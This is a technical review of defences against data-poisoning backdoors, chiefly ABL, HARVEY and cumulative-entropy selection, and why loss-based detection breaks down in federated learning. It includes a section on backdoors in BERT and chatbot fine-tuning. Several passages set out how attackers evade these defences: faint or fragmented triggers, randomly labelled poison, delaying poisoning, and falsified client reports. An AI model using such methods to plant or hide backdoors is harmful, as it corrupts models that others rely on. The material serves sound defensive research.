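This loss lies between 0 and C, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. HARVEY splits the data at C/2. The loss is C · (1 − p), where p is the probability the reference model gives to a picture's label, so HARVEY treats the picture as poisoned if p is above 50%.

| Probability of the label (p) | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy (C = 9.21) | HARVEY's decision |
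|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Poisoned |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.68 | Poisoned |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 5.53 | Clean |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 9.12 | Clean |

(The paper gives ε as 10⁻⁵ but C/2 as 4.6052, which belongs to 10⁻⁴. The slip is harmless if the code really splits at half of C.)

Both losses rise as p falls, so they put the pictures in the same order. The reverse version's advantage is therefore that it has an obvious splitting point. Zhao and Wressnegger report that with ordinary cross-entropy, clean accuracy under the WaNet attack fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. But they apparently split at a loss of 5.0, where p is about 0.007, so HARVEY discarded far too many clean pictures. Splitting at 0.69, the cross-entropy for p = 0.5, would have divided the pictures exactly as reverse cross-entropy does.

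HARVEY has four stages:

1. **Initialisation.** An ordinary model trains on all the data for 20 epochs. The half with the lowest loss become suspects, and the other half counts as clean for now. If all 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures are among the 25,000 suspects, the poisoning rate there is 20% instead of 10%.
2. **Learning the backdoor.** A new reference model trains in 20 rounds. In each round it spends 10 epochs on suspects, using ABL's isolation loss with a threshold of 0.01, and one epoch on gradient ascent over the presumed clean pictures. HARVEY then scores the whole dataset and splits it again at C/2. The half of the new suspects with the lowest loss forms the next round's training set, with a few extra pictures so that no class disappears.
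3. **Meta-splitting.** By now the reference model is so biased towards the target class that most real birds are among the suspects too. HARVEY scores the suspects again with the reference model from the first round, which still separates real birds from patched trucks, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. **Final training.** HARVEY discards the remaining suspects and trains a new model from scratch on the clean set for 100 epochs.

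ABL uses gradient ascent to make a model forget the backdoor, while HARVEY uses it to make a model forget nearly everything else.

With ResNet18, a common image classifier, HARVEY found between 98.54% and 100% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the attack. About a third of the pictures it discarded were clean. The lowest figure was for WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, where 73 poisoned pictures stayed in the training data. WaNet then succeeded only 1.22% of the time, but 73 pictures would be enough for some other attacks to succeed.

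### HARVEY against four older defences

Zhao and Wressnegger compared their own method, HARVEY, with ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD, and ran all the experiments themselves. The six attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, IAB, WaNet and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. The main comparison used the small network WRN16-1 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet34 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. The poisoning rate was 10%, except that the clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. They tried six thresholds for ABL and reported the best result, which should favour it.

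The table gives results for the two larger networks. The printed averages for ResNet18 don't match the individual results, so the CIFAR-10 averages here are recalculated from those results.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: average attack success | CIFAR-10: highest | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: average attack success | Tiny-ImageNet: highest | Tiny-ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
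| None | 99.99% | 100% | 93.77% | 99.86% | 100% | 57.02% |
| ABL | 11.86% | 55.81% | 88.56% | 16.95% | 99.99% | 47.17% |
| DBD | 68.84% | 100% | 91.80% | 100% | 100% | 51.35% |
| D-ST | 29.62% | 99.72% | 92.47% | 20.69% | 97.63% | 56.08% |
| CBD | 18.53% | 69.10% | 89.94% | 3.29% | 17.54% | 50.86% |
| HARVEY | 0.76% | 1.22% | 93.48% | 0.11% | 0.48% | 57.08% |

The attacks that succeeded most often against ABL were WaNet on CIFAR-10 (55.81%) and Blend on Tiny-ImageNet (99.99%). ABL stopped the other five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet almost completely, but it lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points.

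DBD's sorting failed on Tiny-ImageNet. Under the five dirty-label attacks, 19% to 20% of the half it kept as clean was poisoned, about twice the original rate. D-ST's results depended heavily on network size. Against D-ST, the simple BadNets patch succeeded 0.01% of the time with ResNet18 but 99.97% of the time with the small network. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the small network not learning the clean task well enough during sorting. With the same small network, the highest attack success rate against HARVEY was 1.83%.

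HARVEY was slower than ABL and CBD in Zhao and Wressnegger's own timings, although they describe it as slightly faster. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.52 hours, ABL 0.56, CBD 0.60, HARVEY 0.95, D-ST 1.76 and DBD 19.25.

### Keeping only the informative pictures

The next method from the same laboratory, in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026), selects a coreset, a subset of the data informative enough to train a good model. The coreset doesn't need to include every clean picture. Pictures that are easy for the model to learn add little to training, and poisoned pictures are among the easiest.

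The method measures how uncertain the model is about a picture by the entropy of its prediction:

H = −(p₁ · log p₁ + p₂ · log p₂ + … )

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the classes. With ten classes, H is 0 if the model is certain of one class and about 2.30 if it considers all ten equally likely. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on the label. A single measurement is unreliable, especially late in training, when the model is confident about most clean pictures too. The method therefore rescales each epoch's entropy values to between 0 and 1 and averages them over 40 epochs. Poisoned pictures get a low average because the model becomes certain of them early.

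The defence first runs ten warm-up epochs to determine how many pictures to keep. In each of the 40 selection epochs that follow, the model trains on all the pictures, then trains again with softened labels on those it classifies with low confidence. With ten classes, a softened label gives the labelled class a probability of 0.19 and each other class 0.09. This keeps the model's confidence on those pictures low, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. Softened labels are also more stable than gradient ascent because they give training a fixed target. Finally, a new model trains from scratch on the pictures with the highest average entropy.

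On CIFAR-10, the method kept only 54% to 58% of the images, but average clean accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without a defence. It took about as long as ordinary training because the final model trains on less data.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence against eight attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5%, and repeated every CIFAR-10 experiment with five random seeds. They compared it with ASD separately because ASD uses trusted pictures.

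| Defence | Average attack success on CIFAR-10 | Highest average for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 25.58% | 62.35% |
| DBD | 28.66% | 99.82% |
| CBD | 43.94% | 83.08% |
| HARVEY | 15.32% | 75.42% |
| ASD | 8.81% | 34.84% |
| Cumulative entropy | 1.84% | 5.71% |

HARVEY did much worse here than in its own paper because of two attacks that the earlier test didn't include. One uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger and succeeded 39.63% of the time against HARVEY. The other, Adaptive Blend, puts only parts of a faint pattern on the training pictures and succeeded 75.42% of the time. On traffic signs, both attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time. HARVEY kept the other six attacks at about 2% or less on CIFAR-10, which supports the earlier results, but those results were a poor guide to how it would perform against attacks outside the test. The results for cumulative entropy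 call for the same caution because they also come from the method's inventors.

The same experiments also measured how much each defence lowers clean accuracy when the data contains no poison. ABL lowered it from 94.64% to 83.42% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.22% to 37.46% on Tiny-ImageNet, far more than the small losses Li and colleagues reported with other networks and datasets. HARVEY and cumulative entropy each lost less than 1.5 percentage points on both datasets. For a defender who only suspects poison, this loss may matter as much as the attack success rate.

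### One defence, very different scores

ABL and DBD appear in all three sets of experiments, and some of their results seem contradictory. The table compares attack success rates for the same defence, attack, dataset and type of network.

| Defence, attack and dataset | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger, HARVEY | Zhao and Wressnegger, cumulative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 55.81% | 59.99% |
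| DBD, Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 99.91% | 7.25% |
| DBD, clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 100% | 3.85% |
| ABL, Blend, Tiny-ImageNet | not tested | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| ABL, WaNet, Tiny-ImageNet | not tested | 1.68% | 94.82% |

This is partly because the set-ups differ. For the dirty-label attacks, the HARVEY experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, while the other two used 5%. Gao and colleagues searched for the best ABL settings for each attack. The HARVEY experiments used the best of six thresholds, and the 2026 experiments kept the threshold at 0.5.

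Chance also plays a large part. The 59.99% for ABL against WaNet is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 48.83 percentage points. Since each value must lie between 0% and 100%, a spread this large means that most runs ended near one extreme or the other. ABL seems either to remove this backdoor or to miss it almost completely, depending on the random seed. This is probably because ABL isolates suspicious pictures only once, so the result depends on whether that sample contains the poisoned ones.

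This makes single results, including the 55.81%, a poor guide to how strong ABL is. Researchers can average over five runs, but a company usually trains one model and, without the trigger, can't tell whether the defence worked.

### Correct labels, faint triggers and informed attackers

Clean-label attacks remove the mismatch between picture and label that DBD depends on. In the HARVEY experiments on CIFAR-10, DBD set aside half of the dataset and caught 50.46% of the clean-label poison, about as much as random selection would catch. DBD stopped the attack in the other two sets of experiments, so this weakness doesn't always appear.

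ABL, CBD and HARVEY don't need the poisoned images to be mislabelled, as long as the model learns the trigger quickly. All three kept the clean-label attack's success rate below 1% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. However, ABL's clean accuracy dropped to 79.39%, its lowest across the six attacks, probably because the images it unlearns are correctly labelled birds, so unlearning them damages the bird class as well as removing the trigger. The evidence on clean-label attacks is limited, because all three comparisons used the same one.

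Faint or fragmented triggers are a more serious problem, because they undermine the assumption that poison is easy to learn. Adaptive Blend did best against cumulative entropy too. About 0.54% of the selected pictures (roughly 150) were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 5.71% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger call this result suboptimal. They also concede that their method has no theoretical foundation, so although it works in experiments, poisoned pictures may not always have low entropy.

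An attacker who knows the defence can try to exploit its selection rule. Gao and colleagues optimised a trigger so that the loss on poisoned pictures would change much as it does on clean ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD. It probably failed against ASD because they optimised the trigger on a different model from the one they attacked. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY by adding many copies of one clean picture as a decoy that is also easy to learn. The attack success rate stayed below 3%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

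Making the poison harder to learn had more effect. In the 2026 experiments, Zhao and Wressnegger gave some of the poisoned pictures random labels so that the model learned the backdoor more slowly. This also weakens the attack, as Li and colleagues had predicted. When half of the poisoned pictures had random labels, the IAB attack succeeded 71.25% of the time without a defence, down from nearly 100%. But against the cumulative entropy defence it succeeded 30.03% of the time, compared with 1.22% for the ordinary attack without random labels. An attacker who accepts a less reliable backdoor can therefore keep a good part of its effect despite the defence. In all these tests the attacker could only change the data.

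### From class labels to generated text

The evidence for text comes from classification. Zhao and Wressnegger applied cumulative entropy to BERT, a language model from 2018, which they trained to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The attack success rate was 4.9% when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7% when it was a particular sentence structure. With SEEP, a defence designed for text, the rates were 7.4% and 10.0% respectively.

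A sentiment classifier chooses from a short list of labels, one of which is the target class. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker may want an insult, a false claim or faulty code that is worded differently each time, so the defence has no single wrong label to look for. HARVEY, for instance, relies on class labels, because its meta-splitting is meant to recover clean examples of the target class and its reference model trains on a few examples of every class.

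The loss is also harder to interpret. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so HARVEY's 50% rule would classify even a well-learned answer as clean. Averaging the loss over the tokens avoids this but can make the poison hard to detect. If the attacker's message takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token answer, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0, the average falls by only 0.15.

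Fine-tuning also leaves less time to watch the model learn. BERT is already pretrained on a lot of text and adapts quickly, so Zhao and Wressnegger shortened the warm-up from 10 epochs to 5 and the selection from 40 to 10. Companies often fine-tune large language models for only a few epochs. Good results on CIFAR-10 or film reviews are weak evidence that loss curves would expose poison in a chatbot's training data, though some methods, such as ProtegoFed, are built for generated answers.

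### What the defender must be able to see and do

All of these defences use the model's response to individual examples. ABL and HARVEY use the loss on each picture, and DBD uses that loss after the model has learned features without labels. D-ST measures how much the model's response to each picture changes when the picture is transformed, ASD also measures how much each loss drops in one epoch, and cumulative entropy measures the model's uncertainty. CBD doesn't rank examples, but it needs the responses of two models to the same data. An average loss over thousands of examples wouldn't work for any of these defences, because a few hundred poisoned examples would barely change it.

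Most of the defences also need to compare the examples within one dataset repeatedly. Which examples fall in "the lowest 1%" or "the lower half" depends on what else the dataset contains. HARVEY scores all the examples in each of its 20 rounds, cumulative entropy tracks them for 50 epochs before the final model starts training, and DBD goes over the pictures more than 1,000 times.

The defender must also be free to change the training procedure. Depending on the method, the defender may replace the loss, run gradient ascent, ignore some of the labels, train an extra model, or throw a model away and start again. Gao and colleagues state that the defender controls training, and both HARVEY and cumulative entropy assume that the attacker can't influence it.

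## What does the server see of local training?

Li and colleagues designed ABL for a defender who "has full control over the training process", an assumption that doesn't hold in federated learning. The only things their defender doesn't know are how much of the data is poisoned and how the poison is distributed. They had in mind companies, research institutes and government agencies that train their own models on outside data, and cloud services that train models for customers. They say in an appendix that federated learning needs different defences, but they don't explain which parts of ABL would fail there.

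### What ABL needs and what the server receives

| What ABL needs | What ABL uses it for | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of each example at every training step | To choose between gradient descent and gradient ascent | One update per client and round, which combines all the client's examples and steps |
| A ranking of the whole dataset by loss | To isolate the 1% with the lowest loss | No ranking, since each client can rank only its own examples |
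| The isolated examples | To run gradient ascent on them | No examples, since they stay on the clients' machines |
| The average training loss | To decide when to switch from isolation to unlearning | A number, if the clients report it |

The average loss is the easiest of these for clients to supply. Li and colleagues switch stages when the average training loss levels off, and clients can report their average loss without revealing any individual example.

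Clients could also count how many of their examples fall into each range of loss. The server could add up the counts and work out that, say, the lowest 1% of all examples in the federation have a loss below 0.02. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, call this kind of calculation federated analytics, where each device computes something on its own data and engineers see only the combined result. But the server would get only the cut-off, not the examples below it, and a malicious client could invent its counts.

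### What an update hides

The server can't work out the missing losses from the updates, because examples with very different losses can produce the same update. Suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 0, and each example has a value a and a loss of ½(w − a)², so the gradient is w − a. Two clients, P and Q, hold two examples each.

| | Client P | Client Q |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | −3 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
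| Gradients | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| Losses | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average gradient sent to the server | 1 | 1 |

Clients P and Q both send the server 1, so the server can't distinguish them, even though one of P's examples has a loss nine times as high as the other and Q's two examples have the same loss.

Here each client computes one average gradient and sends it. In federated averaging, a client takes many steps first, and each step changes the weight at which it computes the next gradient. Suppose P and Q take one step per example, with a step size of 0.5. Q ends at −0.75. P ends at −0.25 if it starts with the example −3, but at −1.25 if it starts with the example 1. The update therefore depends on the order of the examples as well as their values, and the server knows neither. A client that used the examples −5 and 1, in that order, would end at −0.75, like Q. In the earlier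 example of federated averaging, client C took 300 such steps before it sent anything.

The low losses that ABL looks for are particularly hard to detect in an update. With cross-entropy, backpropagation computes an example's gradient from the gap between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. When the loss is low, this gap is small, so the gradient is generally small too and the example adds little to the update.

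| Probability of the labelled class | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose a client has 990 clean pictures and 10 poisoned ones, and the model gives the label of each clean picture a probability of 0.50 and that of each poisoned picture 0.99. The gaps between these probabilities and 1 add up to 495 for the clean pictures and 0.1 for the poisoned ones, which is about 0.02% of the total. Poisoned pictures affect the update much more while the model is still learning the backdoor. But ABL recognises them by their low loss, and once their loss is low, they barely affect the update.

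### Masks that cancel

Many federations also hide individual updates from the server. With secure aggregation, clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum. Suppose client A's update is +1.00 and client B's is −0.20. Before sending them, the clients agree on a random number that the server doesn't know, say 7.30. A adds it to its update and B subtracts it.

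| | Client A | Client B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | +1.00 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Mask | +7.30 | −7.30 | 0 |
| What the server receives | +8.30 | −7.50 | +0.80 |

The server gets the right sum, but A's 8.30 could stand for any update, because the mask could have been any number. In a real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so even an unusually large update doesn't stand out. Every client shares masks with several others, and the protocol can cancel the masks of clients that drop out. The group has to be reasonably large, because in a group of two, B could subtract its own update from the sum and learn A's.

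Secure aggregation removes the defender's last piece of information about individual clients. In the earlier three-client example, the malicious client A reported a weight of 18.60. Its update of +17.60 is an obvious outlier next to B's −0.20 and C's +0.50. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the weighted average of the updates, +2.00. Three honest clients could have produced the same average, and even if the server flagged it as suspicious, it couldn't identify the client responsible.

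Google has used secure aggregation in large production systems. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report that it can handle models with millions of weights and thousands of clients per round, and that Google used it to train language models for the Gboard keyboard and smart text selection models for Android. For the text selection models, the phones also added a little random noise to their updates, so even the sum was slightly inexact.

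However, Google has since put a different system into production for Gboard. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the earlier system needed secure aggregation, and later a successor called Willow, because the server could otherwise read what the phones uploaded. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs on trusted hardware can decrypt. The team that runs the training still can't see the data, only the results that those programs release.

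Secure aggregation is therefore common enough that a defence shouldn't assume access to individual updates, but it isn't universal. Some research on backdoor defences assumes that it is absent. For example, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) propose shadow learning in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. Clients send their updates individually in this defence, though the researchers say that it could be adapted to secure aggregation.

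### Could the server reconstruct the examples?

Real updates are more informative than those in the toy model because each contains millions of numbers instead of one. Without secure aggregation, the server may be able to use these numbers to work out what the client trained on. Attacks that try to do this are called gradient inversion. A server that recovered the examples and their labels could compute every loss on its own copy of the model and run ABL itself.

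The attacker usually starts with a picture of random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares that with the gradient the client sent. The attacker then adjusts the picture to bring the two gradients closer together, and repeats this process thousands of times.

With some networks, the server can instead calculate a picture exactly from the gradients. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so each neuron takes in every pixel, and only one picture in the batch activates a particular neuron. The gradient for that neuron's weights is the picture's pixel values multiplied by some factor c, and the gradient for its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) is c. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives the pixel values. For example, if the weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.40 and the bias gradient is 0.50, the pixel values are 0.2 and 0.8.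 If several pictures activate the same neuron, the division gives a useless mixture of them.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to separate many of these mixtures. Once the server has recovered one picture, it tries every label to see which fits the gradient. It then calculates how much the picture contributed to the whole gradient and subtracts that amount. If this picture and one other had activated a neuron, that neuron's gradient now contains only the other picture's contribution, so the server can recover that picture too, and so on. From a single gradient, the method recovered 94% to 100% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with the correct labels. The server didn't have to tamper with the model. The best earlier method of this kind stopped at about 65 pictures for a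 network of the same width.

This is the best evidence that a server could see individual examples, but the conditions were very favourable. The test network had only two layers and random initial weights, and each client sent the gradient of one batch without taking any local steps. The method also needs a fully connected first layer, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi expect it to extend to some other networks. Most image classifiers, including the ResNets in the experiments on ABL and its successors, begin with a convolutional layer, which processes small parts of the image separately.

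Results for more realistic image models are much worse for the attacker. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers using the search method. They made the task as easy as they could: each batch contained a single picture, and the attacker knew its label. Only one of the five models, Swin-T, gave away a partly recognisable picture. Two others revealed faint overall colours, and the remaining two produced little more than noise. An attacker with a generative model trained on similar pictures might do better, because Valadi and colleagues left such attacks out. They also tested only vision models, so the risk for text or tables could be different. (The method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows from a table of data.)

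Larger batches make the search harder. *ARES*, a 2026 paper on another inversion attack, attributes this to the contributions of different examples becoming entangled in the gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect on four image datasets and found that higher resolution, more complicated networks and better-trained models also protect the data. The network mattered so much that a single picture was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from ResNet-18.

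Guo and colleagues also tested the search method on clients that train for several local epochs. They scored the results by structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy. The table gives their scores for batches of 16 from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Local epochs | Server simulates local training with the right settings | Server treats the update as a single gradient |
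|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Local steps make inversion harder, but they don't guarantee that it fails. Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging itself resists this kind of attack, which is fair if the server doesn't know how its clients train. But the server normally sends out the training program, so it should know the learning rate and the batch size. When the server knew both, five epochs protected the pictures no better than one. Newer methods also target multi-step updates directly. *NL-SME* (2025), for instance, reconstructs pictures from them without replaying the local training.

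### Why a blurred copy isn't enough

ABL needs much more accurate copies than a privacy attacker does, because a small error can reverse its decision, while the attacker may be satisfied with a blurred face. Suppose the server reconstructs a poisoned picture of a truck labelled "bird", but the copy is too blurred to show the patch in the corner. The real picture has a very low loss because the model recognises the patch, but the copy has a high loss because it looks like a truck with the wrong label. ABL would therefore put the copy among the clean examples.

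Poisoned examples may also be harder to reconstruct than others because they share a label. Guo and colleagues reconstructed batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures and got a similarity of 0.74 when the labels were all different, but 0.41 when the labels were all the same. Pictures with the same label have similar gradients, so the search can't easily separate them.

The server could get sharper copies by tampering with the model it sends out. Guo and colleagues tested one such attack, Robbing the Fed, which adds a specially designed layer at the start of the network. It recovered at least 60 of 64 pictures exactly, even with all 64 in one batch. A related attack, LOKI, sends each client a different version of the added layer, so the server can separate the clients' contributions even under secure aggregation. But a server that makes these changes is itself attacking its clients, and they can detect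 the changes by inspecting the model.

### The privacy promise

Even a perfect reconstruction would defeat the purpose of federated learning, because clients take part on the understanding that their examples stay with them. Daly, Eichner and colleagues call this data minimisation, meaning that each party in the system should get as little information as possible. They list analysing individual updates to infer private details among the things a dishonest or compromised provider might do. A server that reconstructed every client's pictures to look for poison would be doing the same thing, though with better intentions. It would also end up with a central copy of the data, so clients would have no more privacy than if they had uploaded their data and the server had run ABL in the ordinary way.

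A Swedish case suggests how regulators might react. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose. The project then ended and was not extended. The authority has since become more open to federated learning, provided the risks are properly assessed. Still, a defence that depends on inversion would be very hard to justify if the mere possibility of inversion can end a project.

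Using inversion as a defence would also depend on the federation being badly protected. To protect against inversion, Guo and colleagues recommend large batches, several local steps and a check by each client for suspicious changes to the model. Secure aggregation also makes inversion harder. To keep inversion available, the server would have to do without these measures, which would leave the clients' data more exposed to anyone else who obtained the updates.

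### Two constraints on a federated defender

Wang and colleagues state more precisely what a defender in federated learning has to work with. They name two constraints:

1. The server may not access individual training examples. At most, it gets an aggregate gradient or an aggregate representation from each client.
2. Training usually continues over long periods, for example because the data changes over time.

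A representation is the list of features that the model computes from an example. An average of these lists gives the server some information about a client's data, but it has the same weakness as an average gradient. If 5 of a client's 100 "bird" pictures are poisoned, they make up only a twentieth of the average for that class. The server can expect at most one gradient per client, and under secure aggregation it wouldn't get even that.

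The second constraint would be a problem for ABL even if the server could see everything. ABL isolates examples only once, from a dataset that doesn't change. In a federation that trains for months, new poison can arrive long after that. Wang and colleagues found that existing federated defences let a little of the attack through in each round, which over many rounds was enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

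Wang and colleagues also found that a backdoor isn't always the first thing a federated model learns. In their experiments on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the backdoor was easier to learn than the main task when 25% of the clients were malicious. With 3%, the main task was easier, and the model had reached 99% accuracy on it while the attack success rate was still no more than 1%. They measured success on test data, not the loss of each training example, so this isn't a direct test of ABL's isolation stage. But it suggests that when few clients are malicious, even a server with access to every loss might not find the poison among the examples the model learns first.

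## Why can the server not make every client run the defence?

The server can send the defence to every client, but it can't stop a malicious client from running something else. In each round of federated averaging, the server sends clients a training program along with the model, and that program could include ABL's isolation loss, its ranking of examples and its gradient ascent. Each client would then isolate and unlearn its own suspicious examples, so the server, which can't see local training, wouldn't need access to them. But this works only if every client that holds poison runs the program as sent.

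Seeing a client's training losses and making it run ABL are separate problems. If the server could be sure that every client ran ABL, it wouldn't need to see the losses. But if a client can run other code, asking it for more information doesn't help, because the client could falsify what it reports.

### What a malicious client controls

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes what an attacker gains by taking over a client, for example by infecting a phone with malware. The attacker controls the client's data and training procedure, including the learning rate and the number of epochs. It can also change the trained weights before sending them, and behave differently from one round to the next. It doesn't control how the server combines the updates or how honest clients train. The paper points out that federated learning systems didn't check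 whether clients had trained correctly. Special hardware might be able to prove which code a client ran, but ordinary federated averaging doesn't include such a check.

Researchers still assume this kind of attacker. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence that runs on the server, assumes that malicious clients fully control their data and training and can coordinate, but make up less than half of the federation.

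Li and colleagues divide backdoor attackers into those who poison the training data, those who also manipulate the training procedure, and those who directly change the weights of a finished model. They designed ABL against the first type. A malicious client is a stronger attacker because it can do all three to its own copy of the shared model.

An attacker gains a lot by controlling how its clients train. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared two attackers in a federation of 100 clients that trained on CIFAR-10. Both wanted the shared model to classify certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. One attacker only poisoned its clients' data, while the other also controlled their training and changed their weights. The attacker that controlled training did as well with 1% of the clients as the data-poisoning attacker did with 20%.

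The gap was even wider for a model that predicts the next word, though the paper gives two figures for it. Eight fully controlled clients out of about 80,000 matched 400 clients with poisoned data according to the introduction, or about 2,000 according to the results. Sending ABL to every client might hinder an attacker who only poisons data, but an attacker who fully controls clients could leave ABL out.

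### False reports

If the server asks clients to report their losses, or to confirm that they isolated and unlearned 1% of their examples, a malicious client can send whatever answer an honest client would give. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes this in its formal model, where "Byzantine" clients, which may behave in any way, can submit any gradient and any loss.

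Federated averaging already depends on a number that the server can't check. According to *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021), clients declare the size of their own datasets, and the server weights their updates by these figures. In the earlier three-client example, client A holds 100 of the 1,000 examples, so its weight is 0.1. If it claims to hold 900, the total becomes 1,800 and its weight rises to 0.5.

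Some defences use reported losses anyway. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its average training loss in every round. The server then calculates the relative change:

change = |loss in this round − loss in the last round| / loss in the last round

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The server flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. It then gives that client less weight for several rounds. In a test on handwritten digits with five clients, one of which misreported its loss, the shared model's accuracy was 0.84 with this defence and 0.41 without it.

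This rule can catch only implausible reports. If a client reports that its loss fell from 1.00 to 0.90, the change is 10% whether or not the numbers are real. The reason accuracy fell to 0.41 in the undefended test is also unclear. Plain federated averaging ignores reported losses, so a false report alone couldn't have caused the drop. The malicious client presumably sent harmful updates too, but the paper doesn't describe them. It also doesn't measure whether the defence stops a backdoor, which can leave accuracy unchanged.

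The server can avoid relying on clients' reports by calculating a loss itself. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), a trusted server scores each client's update with its own loss function and uses only the updates that score best. Clients can't falsify this score directly, but it measures how well the updated model performs on the server's task, while ABL relies on how quickly the model learned each of the client's examples.

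### Where the early fall in loss happens

The early fall in loss that ABL uses to detect poisoned examples can happen only on a machine that trains on them. If the attacker holds all the poisoned examples, the honest clients' losses do not show this fall. The attacker's machine might show it very clearly, but the attacker has no reason to report it or to unlearn the examples.

In 2021, Li and colleagues considered whether an attacker could keep the loss on poisoned examples above ABL's threshold. They wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this "without manipulating the training procedure", and left the question for future work. It was reasonable to assume that an attacker could not manipulate training on a central dataset, but a malicious client in federated learning can.

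Researchers have since tried to make models learn poisoned data more slowly by changing only the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested an attack that alters poisoned pictures slightly so that a model stays uncertain about them. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without a defence, but 0% of the time against the paper's proposed defence. According to the paper, the attacker tuned the pictures on one model, and they lost their effect on a new model that started from different random weights. The paper doesn't report how well ABL works against this attack.

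However, attackers can sometimes get past ABL without manipulating training. In the same paper's tests on CIFAR-100, ABL kept the success rates of three attacks, including the small patch and WaNet, below 2%. But SIG, which uses wave-like stripes, succeeded 97.61% of the time, and another attack, DUBA, 95.20%. In Li and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, ABL had stopped SIG almost completely. So the 2021 remark is not a guarantee against attackers who control only data.

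A malicious client has an easier task than any of these attackers, because it doesn't have to apply the threshold that would expose its trigger. It can therefore use a trigger that is very easy to learn, whereas an attacker who can only supply data may have to make the poison harder to learn, which tends to weaken the backdoor.

### An attacker who chooses when to start

In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features of the same people or companies. For example, a bank and an invoice agency might each hold some of the information needed to predict whether a company will repay a loan. The server holds the labels. Each client runs its own part of the model on its features and sends the server a list of numbers for each example. The server's part of the model combines these lists into a prediction and calculates the loss.

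Unlike a server in ordinary federated learning, this server can see the loss of every example, but it doesn't control the clients' parts of the model or the data they feed into them. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) argue in *FILTER* that this lack of control is enough to defeat defences based on early differences in loss. A malicious client can delay poisoning until after the early epochs. It can also poison different examples in different epochs, so earlier losses are a poor guide to which examples are poisoned now.

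They tested ABL and their own defence, FILTER, in a federation where two clients each held half of every CIFAR-10 image. Training lasted 100 epochs, and the poisoning rate was 3%. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | First epoch with poison | No defence | ABL | FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 14 | 91.0% | 67.1% | 10.5% |
| Mask | 14 | 88.7% | 71.2% | 17.4% |
| BadVFL | 60 | 73.1% | 82.5% | 23.3% |
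| Optimal Trigger | 80 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

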